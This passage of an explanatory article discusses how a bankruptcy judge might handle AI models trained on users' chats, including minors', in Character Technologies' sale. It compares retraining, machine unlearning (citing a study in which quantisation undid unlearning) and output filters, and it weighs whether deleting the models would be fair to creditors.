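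The opinion guides European regulators but doesn't bind Judge Shannon. Jones wants those regulators to examine any transfer of data or models covered by EU privacy law, but they are unlikely to finish an investigation before the planned closing on 31 December.

### What the judge and the ombudsman can do

Shannon can probably keep a model out of the sale, but directly ordering its destruction would be much harder to justify. Bot Mutiny relays a report that the court can restrict or block the sale of user data, and the same power should extend to models. Destroying a model as a remedy for violating COPPA would normally require a case under that law, with evidence and a finding of liability or a settlement, and a two-day sale hearing is a poor substitute for that process.

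Section 105(a) of the Bankruptcy Code lets a bankruptcy judge issue orders that are "necessary or appropriate" to carry out the Code. The states could cite it, but courts generally don't read it as letting judges enforce whatever other laws seem relevant. The company could also agree to deletion, as the parties did with XY Magazine's subscriber records.

An excluded model would stay with Character Technologies, so the judge would need to say what happens to it, just as with excluded chats.

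If a model goes to the buyer, regulators may find it harder to get it deleted later. For example, if Kentucky wins its lawsuit in 2028, Smirks and Pangs will already own the model and could argue that it bought it free and clear of claims about past conduct. The judge could prevent this argument by stating in the sale order that regulators may still seek to have transferred models deleted. Smirks and Pangs would then have to accept that term or walk away.

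The ombudsman's review probably includes the models, since the order covers "AI-related assets", according to Nguyen. Lucy Thomson has too little time for proper extraction tests, but she could read the company's records of its training data. If the company can't produce those records, the judge should know that before approving the sale.

### Retraining, unlearning and filters

Retraining gives the best protection short of deleting a model without replacing it. The company deletes the affected model, returns to a version that was never trained on the disputed chats, and trains that version again without them. An auditor can check which version the company started from and which data it used. The auditor should also check that the company didn't train the new model on the old one's replies, which could pass on some of what the old model had learned.

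Because some users gave false birthdates, it would be safer to retrain the model only on chats from users who have passed an age check and agreed to this use, or to stop using chats altogether. The characters might become less convincing for a while, but the platform could keep running on the old model until the new one was ready.

Machine unlearning methods are meant to remove the influence of particular data from a model without retraining it from scratch. For example, a developer might train the model to answer differently wherever it would have repeated Maya's conversation, while trying to leave its other answers unchanged. This usually takes less computation than retraining a large model, but it is much harder to verify. If an auditor can't extract her words, the model may no longer contain them, or the auditor may have tried the wrong prompt.

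In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied several unlearning methods to language models and then quantised the models, which means storing the weights less precisely to reduce the cost of running them. Among methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before quantisation and 83% afterwards. The unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding them mostly undid it. Companies routinely quantise their models, so a buyer could restore the deleted material by accident.

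An output filter checks a model's replies before users see them, without changing the model itself. It might block phone numbers or any long passage that matches a stored conversation. Filters are cheap, and an auditor can easily test whether they catch known examples. They reduce the risk that one user will see another's secrets, but they give no protection against an owner who can switch them off. A filter that looks for exact matches also needs a copy of the text it blocks, or at least a coded version of it.

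Retraining seems better than unlearning for this sale because the newer models began as public ones, so the company wouldn't have to start from nothing. A filter would be useful in the meantime.

### Whether deletion would be fair to creditors

Creditors have a serious argument against deleting the models now. The platform can't run without a model, so immediate deletion could drive away the buyer. Deletion is also irreversible, and Kentucky's allegations remain unproven. If the company later won, the creditors couldn't recover the money they had lost. They would bear most of the cost of deletion even though they didn't choose the training data.

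The argument against deleting the model is weaker if the company can retrain an open model at a reasonable price. The bid also pays for the brand, the apps and a large user base, which would all remain if the model were deleted. If the buyer says no other model would be acceptable, much of the value presumably comes from the users' conversations, and the judge has more reason to ask whether the company was entitled to use them. The Kurbo order did not let the companies keep the benefit of children's data just because it was valuable.

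Deleting every model before the hearing ends would be excessive. The judge could let the buyer run the current models but bar it from publishing the weights or licensing them to others. The judge could also set a deadline for replacing any model that the records link to minors' chats, and hold back part of the sale price to pay for the work. Creditors would wait longer for some of their money, but they would lose it only if a model needed replacing.
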